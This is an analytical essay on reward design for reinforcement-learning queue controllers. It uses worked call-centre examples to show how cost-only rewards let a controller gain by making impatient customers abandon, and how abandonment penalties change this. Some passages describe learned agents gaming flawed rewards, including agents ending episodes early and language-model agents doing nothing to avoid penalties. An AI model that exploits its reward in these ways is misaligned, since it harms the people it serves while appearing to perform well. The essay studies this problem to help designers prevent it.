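# Pricing abandonment in reinforcement-learning queue control: penalties, customer values and limits on the abandonment rate

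## Queues, impatient customers and the reward given to a learned controller

Queue control is the problem of deciding which waiting customer a free server should take next. It arises in call centres, hospitals, factories and data centres, and operations researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1960s. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a decision rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers now train such programs to run queues, mostly in simulation, and the usual score falls as more customers wait.

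When an impatient caller hangs up, the wait stops adding to the penalty in that score, so a controller can sometimes score better by losing customers. To prevent this, designers can add a fixed penalty for each lost customer, base the penalty on an estimate of what the customer was worth to the firm or of what the customer lost, or limit the rate at which customers give up.

### Customers who give up

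The standard model of a call centre sorts callers into classes. Within a class, callers arrive at random at an average rate λ. A busy server finishes calls at rate μ, the service rate, so a call takes 1/μ minutes on average. A waiting caller gives up at rate θ, the patience rate, and would wait 1/θ minutes on average if nobody answered. *Scheduling a Multi Class Queue with Many Exponential Servers* (Atar, Mandelbaum and Reiman, 2004) analysed an early version in which every server can take every class. *Dynamic Scheduling of a Parallel-Server Queueing System* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) let each group of servers handle only some classes and fitted the model to call records from a large US bank.

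Both models assume that service times and patience are exponential. Exponential times are memoryless, so a caller who has already waited five minutes is as likely to hang up in the next ten seconds as one who has just joined. This is a strong assumption about people, but it greatly simplifies the models. If q callers are waiting and each gives up at rate θ per minute, the class loses θq callers a minute, however long each has waited.

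Abandonment, or reneging, means leaving the queue after joining it. Balking means deciding not to join, and blocking means that the system does not admit the customer.

Now suppose that the centre has settled down, so that its queues neither grow nor shrink on average, and let s be the average number of servers working on a class. Those servers finish μs calls a minute, while θq callers a minute hang up. Everyone who arrives must leave by one route or the other, so

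λ = μs + θq.

The abandonment rate θq is therefore λ − μs, and the queue length is (λ − μs)/θ, which is the rate at which callers go unserved multiplied by their mean patience. Puha and Ward (2019), in *Scheduling an Overloaded Multiclass Many-Server Queue with Impatient Customers*, derive this balance from a fluid model, an approximation that treats customers as a continuous flow and ignores random fluctuation. He, Wei and Xu (2026), in *Longest-Queue Policies in Dynamic Matching with Abandonments*, use the same balance for markets such as kidney exchange, with matches in place of completed calls.

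The running example is a call centre with 10 servers, each able to take either of two classes.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per minute, λ | 8 | 8 |
| Service rate per minute, μ | 1 | 2 |
| Mean service time, 1/μ | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| Patience rate per minute, θ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean patience, 1/θ | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Holding cost per waiting caller per minute, h | 1 | 1 |
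| Servers needed to serve everyone, λ/μ | 8 | 4 |

Serving everyone would take 12 servers, so the centre is overloaded and some callers must go unserved whatever the controller does. Suppose the controller gives seven servers to class A and three to class B. Class A then completes 7 calls a minute and loses 1, and dividing that loss by θ gives a queue of 10. Class B completes 6, loses 2, and has a queue of 2.

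Other splits change who gives up, but two servers' worth of work always stays undone. Each A caller who gives up would have taken a minute of a server's time, and each B caller half a minute. So if all ten servers stay busy, the centre loses 2 callers a minute if only A callers give up, 4 if only B callers do, and something in between if both do.

The figures in the running example are fluid calculations, which give the direction of an effect and its rough size. Puha and Ward simulated a centre with 100 servers and two classes, each with 60 arrivals per unit of time and a mean service time of one unit, and gave one class priority. Flow balance predicts that the other class should lose a third of its callers, and the simulated result matched. In a variant with more variable service times, the fluid model predicted 20 callers in the low-priority queue and none in the high-priority queue; the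 simulated averages were 18.9 and 1.3. A centre with ten servers, as in the running example, fluctuates more relative to its size, so the fluid figures would be further off than they were in Puha and Ward's simulations.

The shape of the patience distribution affects the predicted queue more than the predicted loss. When Puha and Ward replaced exponential patience with patience spread evenly between zero and two time units, keeping the mean at one, the predicted low-priority queue rose from 20 to 33 while the predicted loss stayed at a third. The expression λ − μs counts lost callers for any patience distribution, but θq holds only when patience is exponential. Puha and Ward note that patience in real call centres is often not exponential.

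### What the controller observes and how its score works

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that observes the state of its environment, chooses an action according to its policy, and then receives a reward. The policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the aim is to find the one with the largest expected sum of rewards.

For a queue, the state is the number of callers of each class who are waiting or in service, and the action is which caller a free server takes. Ata and Kaşıkaralar let servers interrupt calls and resume them later, so their action is how many servers each class gets. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *QGym*, a public collection of simulated queues for testing controllers, that a controller almost always sees only the queue lengths, and not when the next caller will arrive or the current call will end. This does not hurt the controller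 when the times are exponential, because the time already elapsed carries no information about the time remaining. Many classical policies simply give each class a number, called its priority index, and a free server takes a caller from the class with the highest index. A policy can also be a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights.

The usual reward is minus the number of customers waiting at each step. In continuous time, each waiting customer incurs a holding cost of h per minute, and the reward over a short interval is minus the total holding cost accumulated over that interval. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) uses the long-run average holding cost as the objective in its queueing experiments, and Chen and colleagues minimise the total over a fixed period. The router in *Optimising Call Centre Operations using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) loses a point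 for each second a client waits, among other penalties.

This choice rests on Little's law, which equates the average number waiting with the arrival rate times the average wait, so short queues and short waits are the same goal. Murthy, Maguluri and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL*, call total queue length the natural cost for that reason. Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020), in *RL-QN*, also treat average delay and average backlog as equivalent.

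In the networks of *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, and in the basic formulation of Chen and colleagues, a job, like a half-built microchip, leaves only when the servers have finished with it. The controller can therefore shorten the total queue only by completing jobs, which is what the reward is meant to encourage.

Little's law still holds when customers can abandon, but its average wait then covers everyone who joined the queue, including those who gave up. For class A under the seven-three split, a queue of 10 and 8 arrivals a minute imply an average wait of 1.25 minutes. The A callers who get through wait longer, about 1.34 minutes if servers take them in order of arrival, and those who hang up lower the average.

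The reward measures only the present moment, and a good controller has to look further ahead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. For costs the sign flips: the cost-to-go J(x) is the expected future cost from queue state x under the policy in use. A queue that runs forever builds up an infinite total, so in that case J(x) counts only the excess over the long-run average. If g is the average cost per step, c(x) the cost of the current step and x′ the next state, then

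g + J(x) = c(x) + E[J(x′)],

where E stands for the expected value. Murthy and colleagues build their algorithm on this relation. It runs the current policy, estimates from the results what each action would cost in the long run, makes the cheaper actions more likely, and starts again.

The cost-to-go of a queue that nobody will serve any more can be calculated without training. To value the customers left at the end of a planning period, He and colleagues use this cost. Each customer will wait another 1/θ on average, at a cost of h/θ, plus any penalty the designer attaches to an abandonment. In the running example, with no penalty, a waiting A caller adds 10 units of future cost and a waiting B caller adds 1. When a caller hangs up, their remaining cost is removed from the total.

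### How a controller can cause departures

The simplest way for a controller to make customers abandon is to serve their class last. In Puha and Ward's simulations, when one class has priority, almost all of the waiting falls on the other. With no penalty for abandonment, the controller in the running example ends up ranking class A above class B. Class B gets only the servers that A leaves free, and 4 class-B callers a minute run out of patience and leave. The log of the controller's decisions would look normal, because each free server takes a waiting caller.

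A controller can also withhold service by leaving a server idle while people wait, and there can be legitimate reasons to do so. Atar and colleagues give an example in which it is better to reserve the last free server for a possible next caller from a much higher-cost class. *Asymptotically Optimal Idling in the GI/GI/N+GI Queue* (2021) treats idle time as rest that staff need. More rest lowers the cost of overworking them but increases abandonments, and the best policy balances the two.

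In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) trained a controller for a small simulated call centre. Its only decision, made every 30 minutes, was which staff should answer calls and which should do back-office work. Their first reward function subtracts points when average waits, abandonment or staff utilisation pass certain thresholds. It also subtracts 20 points for every back-office task still open at the end. It subtracts nothing for abandonment itself unless a contact group loses more than 30% of its callers in a half-hour.

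Announcements affect callers' patience. If the controller chooses what callers hear about the expected wait, a discouraging message can make some balk and others hang up sooner. Suppose that under the seven-three split such a message doubled class B's patience rate from 1 to 2 without changing how many callers joined. Class B would still lose 2 callers a minute, because that number depends only on arrivals and servers, but its queue would fall from 2 to 1. The holding cost would halve even though no caller had received better service.

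The last way to control a queue is to refuse entry. *Learning-based Optimal Admission Control in a Single Server Queuing System* (2022) studies a controller that learns when to do this, and measures its losses against an optimal rule that knows the system's parameters. A blocked caller counts as neither waiting nor abandoning, so a controller penalized for abandonments can reduce its penalty by blocking callers.

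### Incentive and means

A controller sheds customers when it causes them to leave unserved because their leaving improves its objective. Shedding requires both an incentive and a means, and a system can have one without the other. The reward creates the incentive when it makes the cost-to-go lower without a customer than with them. The means depends on which actions the designer has given the controller.

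Suppose a call centre has a single class of caller, and its servers must answer in order of arrival and may not idle. The controller has an incentive to cause hang-ups, because every one improves its score, but none of its available actions makes a hang-up more likely.

Idling, by contrast, raises the holding cost in the running example. If the controller sends home one of the three servers on class B, the class completes 2 fewer calls a minute and its queue grows from 2 to 4. The controller can therefore drive callers away by idling servers, but a plain holding cost gives it no incentive to do so. Puha and Ward likewise observe that, for a single class, the best policy never lets a server idle while someone waits. Adding a charge for busy staff or unfinished paperwork, as Ghasemloo and colleagues do, may create an incentive to idle. The controller already has an incentive to make the discouraging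 announcement, because it lowers the holding cost.

A designer can therefore change how an abandonment affects the reward or restrict the controller's actions. Announcements and admission decisions are fairly easy to take away from the controller, but the choice of whom to serve is not, because making that choice is what the controller is for, and in overload some customers will leave no matter whom it serves.

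For the same reason, a count of lost callers does not prove shedding. If the ten servers took all callers in order of arrival, with no learning, the fluid calculation gives a wait of about 31 seconds for everyone who got through, and losses of roughly 3.2 class-B callers and 0.4 class-A callers a minute. Most of class B's losses under a trained controller could therefore come from B callers' short patience alone. The evidence of shedding would be how far the controller's choices raise losses above this baseline.

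## What a departure is worth when nothing is charged for it

Let x record how many callers of each class are in the centre, and suppose that one waiting class-i caller hangs up. The controller pays the abandonment penalty p, if the designer has set one, and carries on with one customer fewer. Write x − eᵢ for the state without that caller. The departure lowers the controller's expected cost when

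p < J(x) − J(x − eᵢ).

The right-hand side is the future cost the caller would have added by staying. With p = 0, a departure helps whenever having one fewer customer lowers future cost.

Part of that future cost is the caller's own remaining wait, and the rest is the delay they would have caused other people. *Robust Queueing for Single-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2026) describes this second part as a feedback loop in which the length of the wait affects which customers stay, and those customers determine how much work later arrivals find ahead of them.

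### A queue that empties

A small example shows how large the gain can be. A single server, whose calls last 2 minutes on average, is busy with one caller while n others wait. Nobody else arrives, nobody hangs up, and each minute of waiting costs 1. The first caller in line waits 2 minutes on average, the second 4, and the last 2n, so the total is

2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1) minutes.

With one fewer caller, the total would be (n − 1)n, so a departure saves 2n minutes. That is 6 minutes when three callers are waiting and 60 when thirty are. A fixed penalty that outweighs the gain in a short queue may therefore be too small in a long one.

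The total wait falls by the same 2n minutes whichever caller leaves. If the caller in position k hangs up, their own wait of 2k minutes disappears and each of the n − k people behind them waits 2 minutes less. The saving consists entirely of the caller's own wait if the last in line leaves, but nearly all of it goes to the others if the first does.

If callers can hang up, the gain is at most h/θ, however long the queue is. A controller can always ignore an extra caller until they give up, so under the best policy that caller never adds more than this amount. In the running example, the limit is 10 for a class-A caller and 1 for a class-B caller.

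Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, measured how missing patients affect the waits of the rest. They trained a controller to assign rooms and staff in a simulated hospital laboratory for heart ultrasound, deducting 4 points a minute for each waiting patient who had arrived on time and 2 for each who had arrived late. When they raised the share of patients who didn't turn up from 10% to 40%, average weighted waits fell for every category of patient under both the learned controller and a hand-written rule. The controller stood to gain from absences but could not cause them, because it had no influence over who turned up and the simulated patients did not give up once they had arrived.

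### The running example with no penalty

In the running call-centre example, the controller can affect abandonment because it chooses which class waits. Each of the two extreme policies gives one class every server it can use and leaves the remaining servers to the other class.

| | Class A first | Class B first |
|---|---|---|
| Servers on A and on B | 8 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
| Calls completed per minute | 12 | 14 |
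| Callers lost per minute | 4, all class B | 2, all class A |
| Share of all arrivals lost | 25% | 12.5% |
| Callers waiting | 4, all class B | 20, all class A |
| Holding cost per minute | 4 | 20 |

With p = 0, serving class A first scores better, although it loses twice as many callers. In one minute, a server can complete one A call, which saves 10 minutes of waiting, or two B calls, which save 1 minute each. Moving one server from B to A shortens the combined queue by 8 callers, and the score keeps improving with further moves until class A has all the servers it can use.

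Because a class with q callers waiting loses them at rate θq, it accumulates 1/θ minutes of waiting for every caller it loses. Over a long run, a holding cost of h per minute therefore amounts to a charge of h/θ per abandonment. Four lost B callers at 1 each make 4, and two lost A callers at 10 each make 20, which are the holding costs in the table. So a designer who sets no abandonment penalty still puts an implicit price on losing a customer, and that price is lowest for the least patient customers.

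This is consistent with the departure test, under which every hang-up counts as a gain, because the test applies to a caller who is already waiting. To produce a steady flow of hang-ups, the controller must first keep people waiting. Each departure takes 10 minutes of waiting in class A but only 1 in class B, so it is better to lose B callers.

The gain per caller follows from the same figures. When class B is served first, an extra B caller hardly waits but takes half a minute of a server's time. The server could have completed half an A call in that time, and each unserved A caller adds 10 to the future cost, so answering the B caller adds 5. Ignoring the B caller until they hang up adds 1, so the controller lowers the future cost by 4 for each B caller it leaves to hang up. Serving class A first loses 4 B callers a minute, which accounts for the whole difference of 16 between the two holding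 costs.

One argument for this ranking is that the wait, averaged over everyone who joins, is 15 seconds when class A goes first and 75 seconds when class B does. Someone who cared only about waiting time would make the same choice as the controller, but the reward ignores whether a wait ended in an answered call. The extra harm is also smaller than the headline figure of 4 suggests. Compared with first-come-first-served, the trained controller loses about 0.8 more B callers and about 0.4 fewer A callers a minute.

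### A cost that makes serving nobody optimal

The holding cost so far applies only to waiting callers. Some designers instead apply it to everyone in the system, including callers in service. Without abandonment, the choice hardly matters because, as long as the servers keep up with arrivals, the average number of callers in service is λ/μ under any policy. Including them therefore adds the same constant to every policy's score.

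Atar and colleagues consider a cost equal to the number of customers of one class in the system. If the abandonment rate θ is no greater than the service rate μ, customers leave at least as fast through service as by giving up, and a good policy serves as many as it can. If θ is greater than μ, they leave faster by giving up, so the policy with the lowest cost never serves anyone.

Neither class in the running example meets that condition, since μ exceeds θ in both. Suppose instead that class-B calls lasted 2 minutes on average rather than 30 seconds, while mean patience stayed at 1 minute, and all ten servers worked on class B alone. They would complete 5 calls a minute, and 3 callers a minute would hang up. The system would hold 13 callers, 10 in service and 3 waiting. If the servers answered no calls, all 8 arrivals a minute would hang up and the system would hold only 8 callers. The count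 is higher when the servers work because an answered call lasts 2 minutes on average, while an ignored caller hangs up after an average of 1.

This requires only that calls last longer, on average, than callers are willing to wait. A designer can avoid it by basing the penalty only on the number of callers waiting.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) report a related failure in language-model agents trained to complete tasks without breaking rules, such as acting before a required check. When penalties for bad moves were the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalties. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. Adding a reward for completing the task kept success high and nearly eliminated violations. The mechanism is different in the queue, where inaction lowers costs because customers leave sooner, but in both cases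 the objective contains only costs and no reward for finished work.

### Why idling does not pay when only the queue is charged

If the cost is linear in the number of callers waiting, leaving a server idle never helps, even when θ is greater than μ. Atar and colleagues argue this with a coupling, which compares two copies of a system driven by the same random events.

In the first copy, the policy at some moment leaves a server idle while a caller waits. The second copy is identical, except that it sends this caller to the idle server. Call the same caller in the first copy the twin. Because expected abandonments equal θ times expected waiting time, as Atar and colleagues prove, it is enough to compare how many callers each copy loses, with each loss weighted by h/θ. The second copy keeps the caller in service until the first of three events:

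1. The call ends. The second copy has served a caller whose twin is still waiting and may yet hang up. From then on the second copy can imitate the first, leaving a server idle if the first copy serves the twin, so its cost is no higher.
2. The twin hangs up. The first copy has now lost a caller, and the second has not. At worst the second copy's caller returns to the queue and hangs up later. That is the same loss at a later date, and it costs no more, because the objective discounts future costs.
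3. The first copy's policy needs the server for someone else. The second copy returns its caller to the queue, and the two copies are identical again, with the same number of losses.

Repeating the change wherever the original policy idles produces a policy that never leaves a server idle while someone waits, at no greater expected cost. Counting losses instead of minutes matters in the second case because a caller who returns to the queue may wait longer than the twin did. On that run, a direct comparison of waiting times could favor the original policy.

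The conversion from waiting time to losses fails for a class whose customers never abandon. For that case, and for any cost that rises with queue length, Atar and colleagues sketch a second coupling, which requires θ ≤ μ in every class. When the second copy completes the call, the twin hangs up at the same moment with probability θ/μ, and otherwise stays and draws a new patience time. In the running example, that probability is 10% for class A and 50% for class B. The twin still abandons at rate θ overall, but never before the second copy's caller has left, so the second copy's queue is never the longer of the two.

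Atar and colleagues describe these arguments as proof outlines and leave a full treatment to later work. The third case also depends on being able to interrupt a call and resume it later, which a telephone centre can rarely do. Idling can help when calls can't be interrupted, as in their example of reserving the last free server, or when the cost jumps at a threshold instead of rising steadily with the queue.

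The result also concerns the best policy, and a controller may idle before it has learned that policy. Early in training, the controller built by Sun and colleagues left rooms and staff idle while patients who could have been examined were waiting. The researchers added a penalty of 10 points a minute for each such patient. Patients in that simulation could not abandon, so the idling drove none of them away, and Sun and colleagues treated it as a training failure.

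Under a linear queue cost, then, a well-trained controller that can interrupt calls sheds customers through the order in which it serves them. The fully trained controller in the ultrasound laboratory also chose its order according to the penalties in its reward. It tended to leave early patients waiting, because their waits counted for little in the reward. In busy hours it was slower to take late patients, whose waiting was penalized half as much as that of on-time patients.

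### Episodes that end early

Reinforcement-learning researchers have met a similar problem in tasks that the agent can end itself. Training is usually divided into episodes, such as one game or one attempt at a maze, and the agent receives no reward after an episode ends. If every step carries a negative reward, the agent gets a higher total by ending the episode than by continuing.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent takes an action that is certain to end its existence at once if all rewards are negative, and avoids such actions if rewards are never negative and it can still earn something. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to switch the behaviour, although subtracting a constant from every reward makes no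 difference to an agent whose run cannot end.

The effect also appears in practice. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second program learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent earns reward when the program mistakes its actions for the expert's. Early in training the program seldom makes this mistake, so one common form of the reward is mostly negative, and agents often end the episode early instead of learning to imitate. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the implicit zero reward after the end of an episode with a learned one. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the same bias outside imitation learning. When rewards are always negative, the agent tends to return to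 endpoints it has already reached, even if they mean that the task has failed.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) describe the closest parallel to a queue in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, and call the effect termination bias. They trained imitating agents in five small grid worlds. In two, an episode could end only at the goal, so negative rewards led the agent to complete the task to stop the losses, even when the reward carried no information about the expert. The other three worlds had additional exits, such as a wrong door or a pool of lava, and agents trained there on negative rewards settled on poor policies.

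A queue in which customers leave only after service is like the first kind of world, and abandonment adds a second exit. A controller tested only in simulators without abandonment could therefore seem to work even if its reward is flawed. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, avoids this problem by using a pair of tests. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards leaving does well in the −1 test but badly in the +1 test.

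The parallel with an agent that ends its own episodes early is limited, because a queue controller keeps running after a customer leaves, and only that customer's contribution to the cost ends. The controller can also make a customer leave only by keeping them waiting until their patience runs out. This is harder to spot than an agent ending its episodes after three steps, because a caller who hangs up looks like any other impatient caller.

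Jena and colleagues also found that the remedy proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues worked poorly in environments with several exits. The remedy learns a value for the end of an episode, and that value may not distinguish success from failure. A penalty on every departure from a queue would have the same defect, so the penalty has to depend on whether the customer's call was completed or abandoned.

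*MobileGUI-RL* (2025) applies a penalty of this kind to agents that operate smartphone apps. These agents often learned to give up early on difficult tasks, in this case because rewards were rare rather than negative. To correct this, the method penalizes an agent for stopping before the task is complete, and the penalty shrinks steadily the later the agent stops.

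## A fixed penalty for each abandonment

The simplest way to price only abandoned calls is to add a fixed penalty p to the controller's cost whenever a waiting caller hangs up. With a holding cost of 1 per minute, p = 8 means the designer considers a hang-up as bad as eight minutes of waiting.

### The penalty as an extra holding cost

When patience is exponential, each minute in the queue carries an expected penalty of θp on top of the holding cost, and the full cost per waiting caller per minute is

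c = h + θp.

In the running example, c is 1 + 0.1p for class A and 1 + p for class B. A designer can charge p at each hang-up or c for each minute of waiting. Under any given policy, both methods give the same expected total, so the same policy is best for both.

*Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2025) uses the per-minute version of the penalty to train a neural-network scheduler for call centres with up to 500 classes of caller. Its cost function has no separate term for hang-ups. The per-minute version also gives a steadier training signal, because it replaces occasional large penalties with small regular ones.

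### The overload index

A class with s servers has (λ − μs)/θ callers waiting, by the flow balance, so it costs

c(λ − μs)/θ = (h/θ + p)(λ − μs)

per minute. One more server completes another μ calls a minute, which lowers the cost by

cμ/θ = μ(h/θ + p).

This saving is the class's priority index. In overload, the cheapest allocation assigns servers to classes in descending order of index, giving each class all the servers it can use until none remain.

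The factor in brackets is the cost of one unserved caller, who waits 1/θ minutes on average, then abandons and incurs the penalty. The service rate μ is the number of such callers one server can answer per minute. The ranking doesn't depend on the arrival rate, so it can be computed without forecasting demand.

If there is no penalty and every class is equally patient, the index ranks the classes in the same order as the cμ rule, which operations researchers have used since the 1950s for queues without abandonment. If there is no holding cost, the index is μp and patience has no effect on it.

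With a holding cost, more patient customers rank higher. Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2010), in *The cµ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, point out that patience can differ greatly between customers who telephone and those who e-mail. Suppose the call centre also answered e-mails, which took a minute each and whose senders gave up after a day on average. With the same holding cost of 1, the e-mails' index would be 1,440 + p, and they would outrank class-B calls until the penalty passed 1,438. Giving e-mails a lower holding cost corrects this.

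Atar and colleagues proved that the rule is asymptotically optimal in overload. As the centre grows, with arrivals rising in proportion to the number of servers, the average cost per server approaches the minimum in the fluid calculation. No policy can do better in this limit, even one with advance knowledge of arrivals. The proof assumes that

- callers arrive at random at a constant average rate;
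- service times and patience are exponential;
- every server can take every class;
- the holding cost is linear and applies only to waiting callers;
- the objective is the long-run average cost.

It covers centres that can interrupt calls and centres that cannot. For those that cannot, it also assumes that the centre starts close to its long-run state.

The rule can fail over a finite period. Suppose one A caller and one B caller are waiting for a single free server, nobody else will arrive, and p = 0. If the server takes the A caller first, the B caller waits half a minute on average before the server becomes free or that caller hangs up. If the server takes the B caller first, the A caller waits about 0.48 minutes. Taking the B caller first is therefore slightly better, although class A has an index of 10 and class B an index of 2.

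The theorem also doesn't help in choosing the order of service at a centre with enough servers to meet demand. In the fluid model, such a centre has no queue under any policy that keeps its servers busy, so every order of service has the same cost.

### The running example with a penalty

Serving class A first costs 4 + 4p per minute in the running example, and serving class B first costs 20 + 2p.

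| Penalty p | Index of A, 10 + p | Index of B, 2 + 2p | Cost with A first | Cost with B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| 15 | 25 | 32 | 64 | 50 |

The order reverses at p = 8, which is also the shadow price of a limit on abandonment between the two extremes. Above 8, the centre loses 2 callers a minute instead of 4, but all of them are now class A. The controller leaves class A short of servers because a server can answer two B calls in the time one A call takes, and so avoid two penalties instead of one.

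Serving class B first reduces the loss but increases waiting. The queue grows from 4 callers to 20. The B callers who get through when class A goes first wait about 42 seconds, if servers take them in order of arrival, compared with about 2.9 minutes for the A callers who get through when class B goes first.

Compared with first-come-first-served, which loses about 0.4 class A callers a minute, the controller is now shedding class A. It loses about 1.6 more A callers a minute and about 3.2 fewer B callers. This is an improvement if only the total number of lost callers matters, but class A callers are worse off.

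The lost callers also switch abruptly at p = 8, from all class B just below it to all class A just above it. At exactly 8, every split of the ten busy servers between these extremes has the same cost, 36. No common penalty therefore makes sharing the losses between the classes better than taking them all from one class.

### When calls last equally long

If B calls also last a minute, μ = 1 for both classes. Ten busy servers complete 10 calls a minute while 16 callers arrive, so 6 callers a minute must leave unserved, whichever class is served first. The cost is 6 + 6p with class A first and 60 + 6p with class B first. The difference is 54 for every p, so a common penalty does not affect whom the controller serves.

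The indices show the same thing, because they become 10 + p for class A and 1 + p for class B, and the gap between them stays at 9 whatever the penalty p. Raising the penalty would therefore worsen the controller's score without changing its decisions. Puha and Ward's simulated centre, where both classes had the same mean service time, must likewise lose about 20 callers per unit of time whichever class has priority.

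Equal penalties do not change the order here. Class B goes first once its penalty exceeds class A's by more than 9, the difference between the two classes' waiting costs per unserved caller.

Controllers trained with penalties of 0, 10 and 100 could all be optimal and still lose the same number of callers. A designer who saw this in testing might easily mistake it for a training failure.

### Charging callers in service as well

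A penalty has another purpose if the holding cost applies to everyone in the system, because serving nobody can then be the cheapest policy. Consider a single caller and a free server. Serving the caller costs h/μ, since the holding cost continues until the call ends. Ignoring the caller costs h/θ + p. Serving is therefore cheaper only if

p > h(1/μ − 1/θ).

Ayesta, Jacko and Novak prove the equivalent condition for a discrete-time model in *A Nearly-Optimal Index Rule for Scheduling of Users with Abandonment*. In the running example, the right-hand side is negative for both classes, so even a penalty of zero satisfies the condition. If calls instead last 2 minutes on average and mean patience is 1 minute, then μ = 0.5, θ = 1 and the penalty must exceed 1.

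The threshold is the same in the earlier case, where ten servers faced 8 such callers a minute. Serving them costs 13 + 3p a minute and ignoring everyone costs 8 + 8p, so the two costs are equal at p = 1.

Ayesta and colleagues also computed the best policy numerically for a single server and two classes. In one set of cases, customers in both classes abandoned several times faster than the server could serve them, and the penalty for each abandonment equalled the penalty for one unit of waiting time. This penalty of 1 was below the minimum the formula requires, which is 2 for one class and about 1.4 for the other. The best policy was to let everyone leave, and rules that always served someone incurred much higher total penalties.

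When several classes compete, Ayesta and colleagues replace the index with μ(h/θ + p) − h and leave the server idle if the index is negative for every class. Both classes in the running example have the same h, so subtracting it does not affect their order, which still reverses at 8. If the holding costs differ, subtracting them can change the order.

### The departure test with a penalty

In the emptying queue with two-minute calls, a departure saves 2n when n callers are waiting. A penalty of 15 is enough when seven are waiting, because the departure saves only 14. With eight waiting, the departure saves 16, so the controller gains 1. With thirty waiting, it gains 45.

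If the waiting room holds at most thirty people, any penalty above 60 works. Otherwise the charge has to grow with the queue.

In an overloaded centre, a larger penalty may not help at all, because it also raises the penalties expected in future. In the running example with p = 15, class B goes first. One more waiting A caller adds 10 in waiting costs and, because it leads in the long run to one more abandonment, 15 in penalties. If an A caller hangs up now, the controller incurs a penalty of 15 but avoids that total of 25, a net gain of 10. The gain is the same at any penalty high enough to keep class B first, because the penalty incurred now cancels the one avoided later.

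For class B, however, each abandonment leaves the controller worse off by 2.5. Answering one more B caller displaces half an A call, which adds 12.5 (half of 25) to the future cost. If the B caller abandons, the controller avoids that 12.5 but incurs a penalty of 15.

A penalty can thus deter the controller from driving away customers in the class served first, but not in the class that bears the losses, where the controller only incurs the penalty sooner. For example, the discouraging announcement leaves class B's losses at 2 callers a minute, so the controller incurs a penalty of 2p a minute with or without it. The announcement still lowers the holding cost by 1, so no value of p removes the incentive to make it.

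### Other ways to charge for abandonment

Separate penalties let the designer choose which class bears the losses. In the running example, class A goes first if

10 + p_A > 2 + 2p_B.

If the penalty for losing a B caller is 15, the penalty for losing an A caller must be above 22 to protect class A, because A calls are longer. Puha and Ward suggest that abandonment costs might differ because some classes bring in more revenue. Whatever the reason, separate penalties do not reduce the amount of unfinished work.

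A designer could instead reward completed calls. In the long run, everyone who joins the queue either completes a call or hangs up, so a reward of r per completion has the same effect as a penalty of r per abandonment, apart from a constant. Serving class A first completes 12 calls a minute and costs 4 − 12r, while serving class B first completes 14 and costs 20 − 14r. As with the penalty, serving class A first costs less when r is below 8, and serving class B first costs less when r is above 8. The two methods differ when the controller can influence who joins, because blocking a caller avoids any abandonment penalty but also gives up any completion reward.

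Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs, can greatly change the break-even penalty. Many reinforcement-learning controllers use it, and Ayesta and colleagues derive a heuristic index for this case. If each second's costs count 0.99 times as much as those of the second before, costs a minute away count for about 55%. In the running example, their formula then gives a break-even penalty of about 0.5 instead of 8. The penalty is lower because most of an ignored A caller's ten minutes of waiting is far enough in the future to have little weight, whereas an ignored B caller will probably hang up soon. With a penalty of 1, class B would get priority in the discounted problem, but class A would get priority in the long-run one.

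#### Costs that rise faster than the queue

All of these versions charge the same amount for the twentieth waiting caller as for the first. In *Index Policies for a Multi-Class Queue with Convex Holding Cost and Abandonments*, Larrañaga, Ayesta and Verloop study costs that rise faster than the queue length. They imagine paying the controller a subsidy for leaving a class unserved. The index is the subsidy at which serving and not serving the class are equally good.

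With a linear cost, this method gives the same index as before, which depends on neither the arrival rate nor the number waiting. A convex cost makes the index change with queue length, so the controller can switch between classes as their queues grow and shrink.

A convex holding cost also makes the losses shift gradually between classes as the penalty rises. Suppose q waiting callers cost q²/2 per minute instead of q. In the fluid calculation for the running example, the best policy with no penalty loses about 0.1 A callers and 3.8 B callers a minute. At p = 100, it loses about 1.0 A callers and 1.9 B callers. Class B gets complete priority only when the penalty reaches 200. A designer who wants the classes to share the losses can therefore use a convex holding cost, but can't get this result from a common penalty with a linear holding cost.

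#### Patience that changes during the wait

When patience is not exponential, θp no longer gives the expected penalty per minute. But Puha and Ward show that if abandonment is the only cost, the fluid solution ranks classes by the penalty multiplied by μ, whatever the shape of the patience distribution.

When there is also a holding cost, the shape of the patience distribution matters because it changes the length of the queue. Suppose patience in the running example is spread evenly between zero and twice its mean for each class, with the means still 10 minutes and 1 minute. Puha and Ward's formula gives a queue of 6 when class A goes first and 35 when class B does. The costs become 6 + 4p and 35 + 2p, and the break-even penalty rises from 8 to 14.5. A designer who measured mean patience correctly but assumed it was exponential might set a penalty of 10 to protect class B, but the best policy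 would still put class A first.

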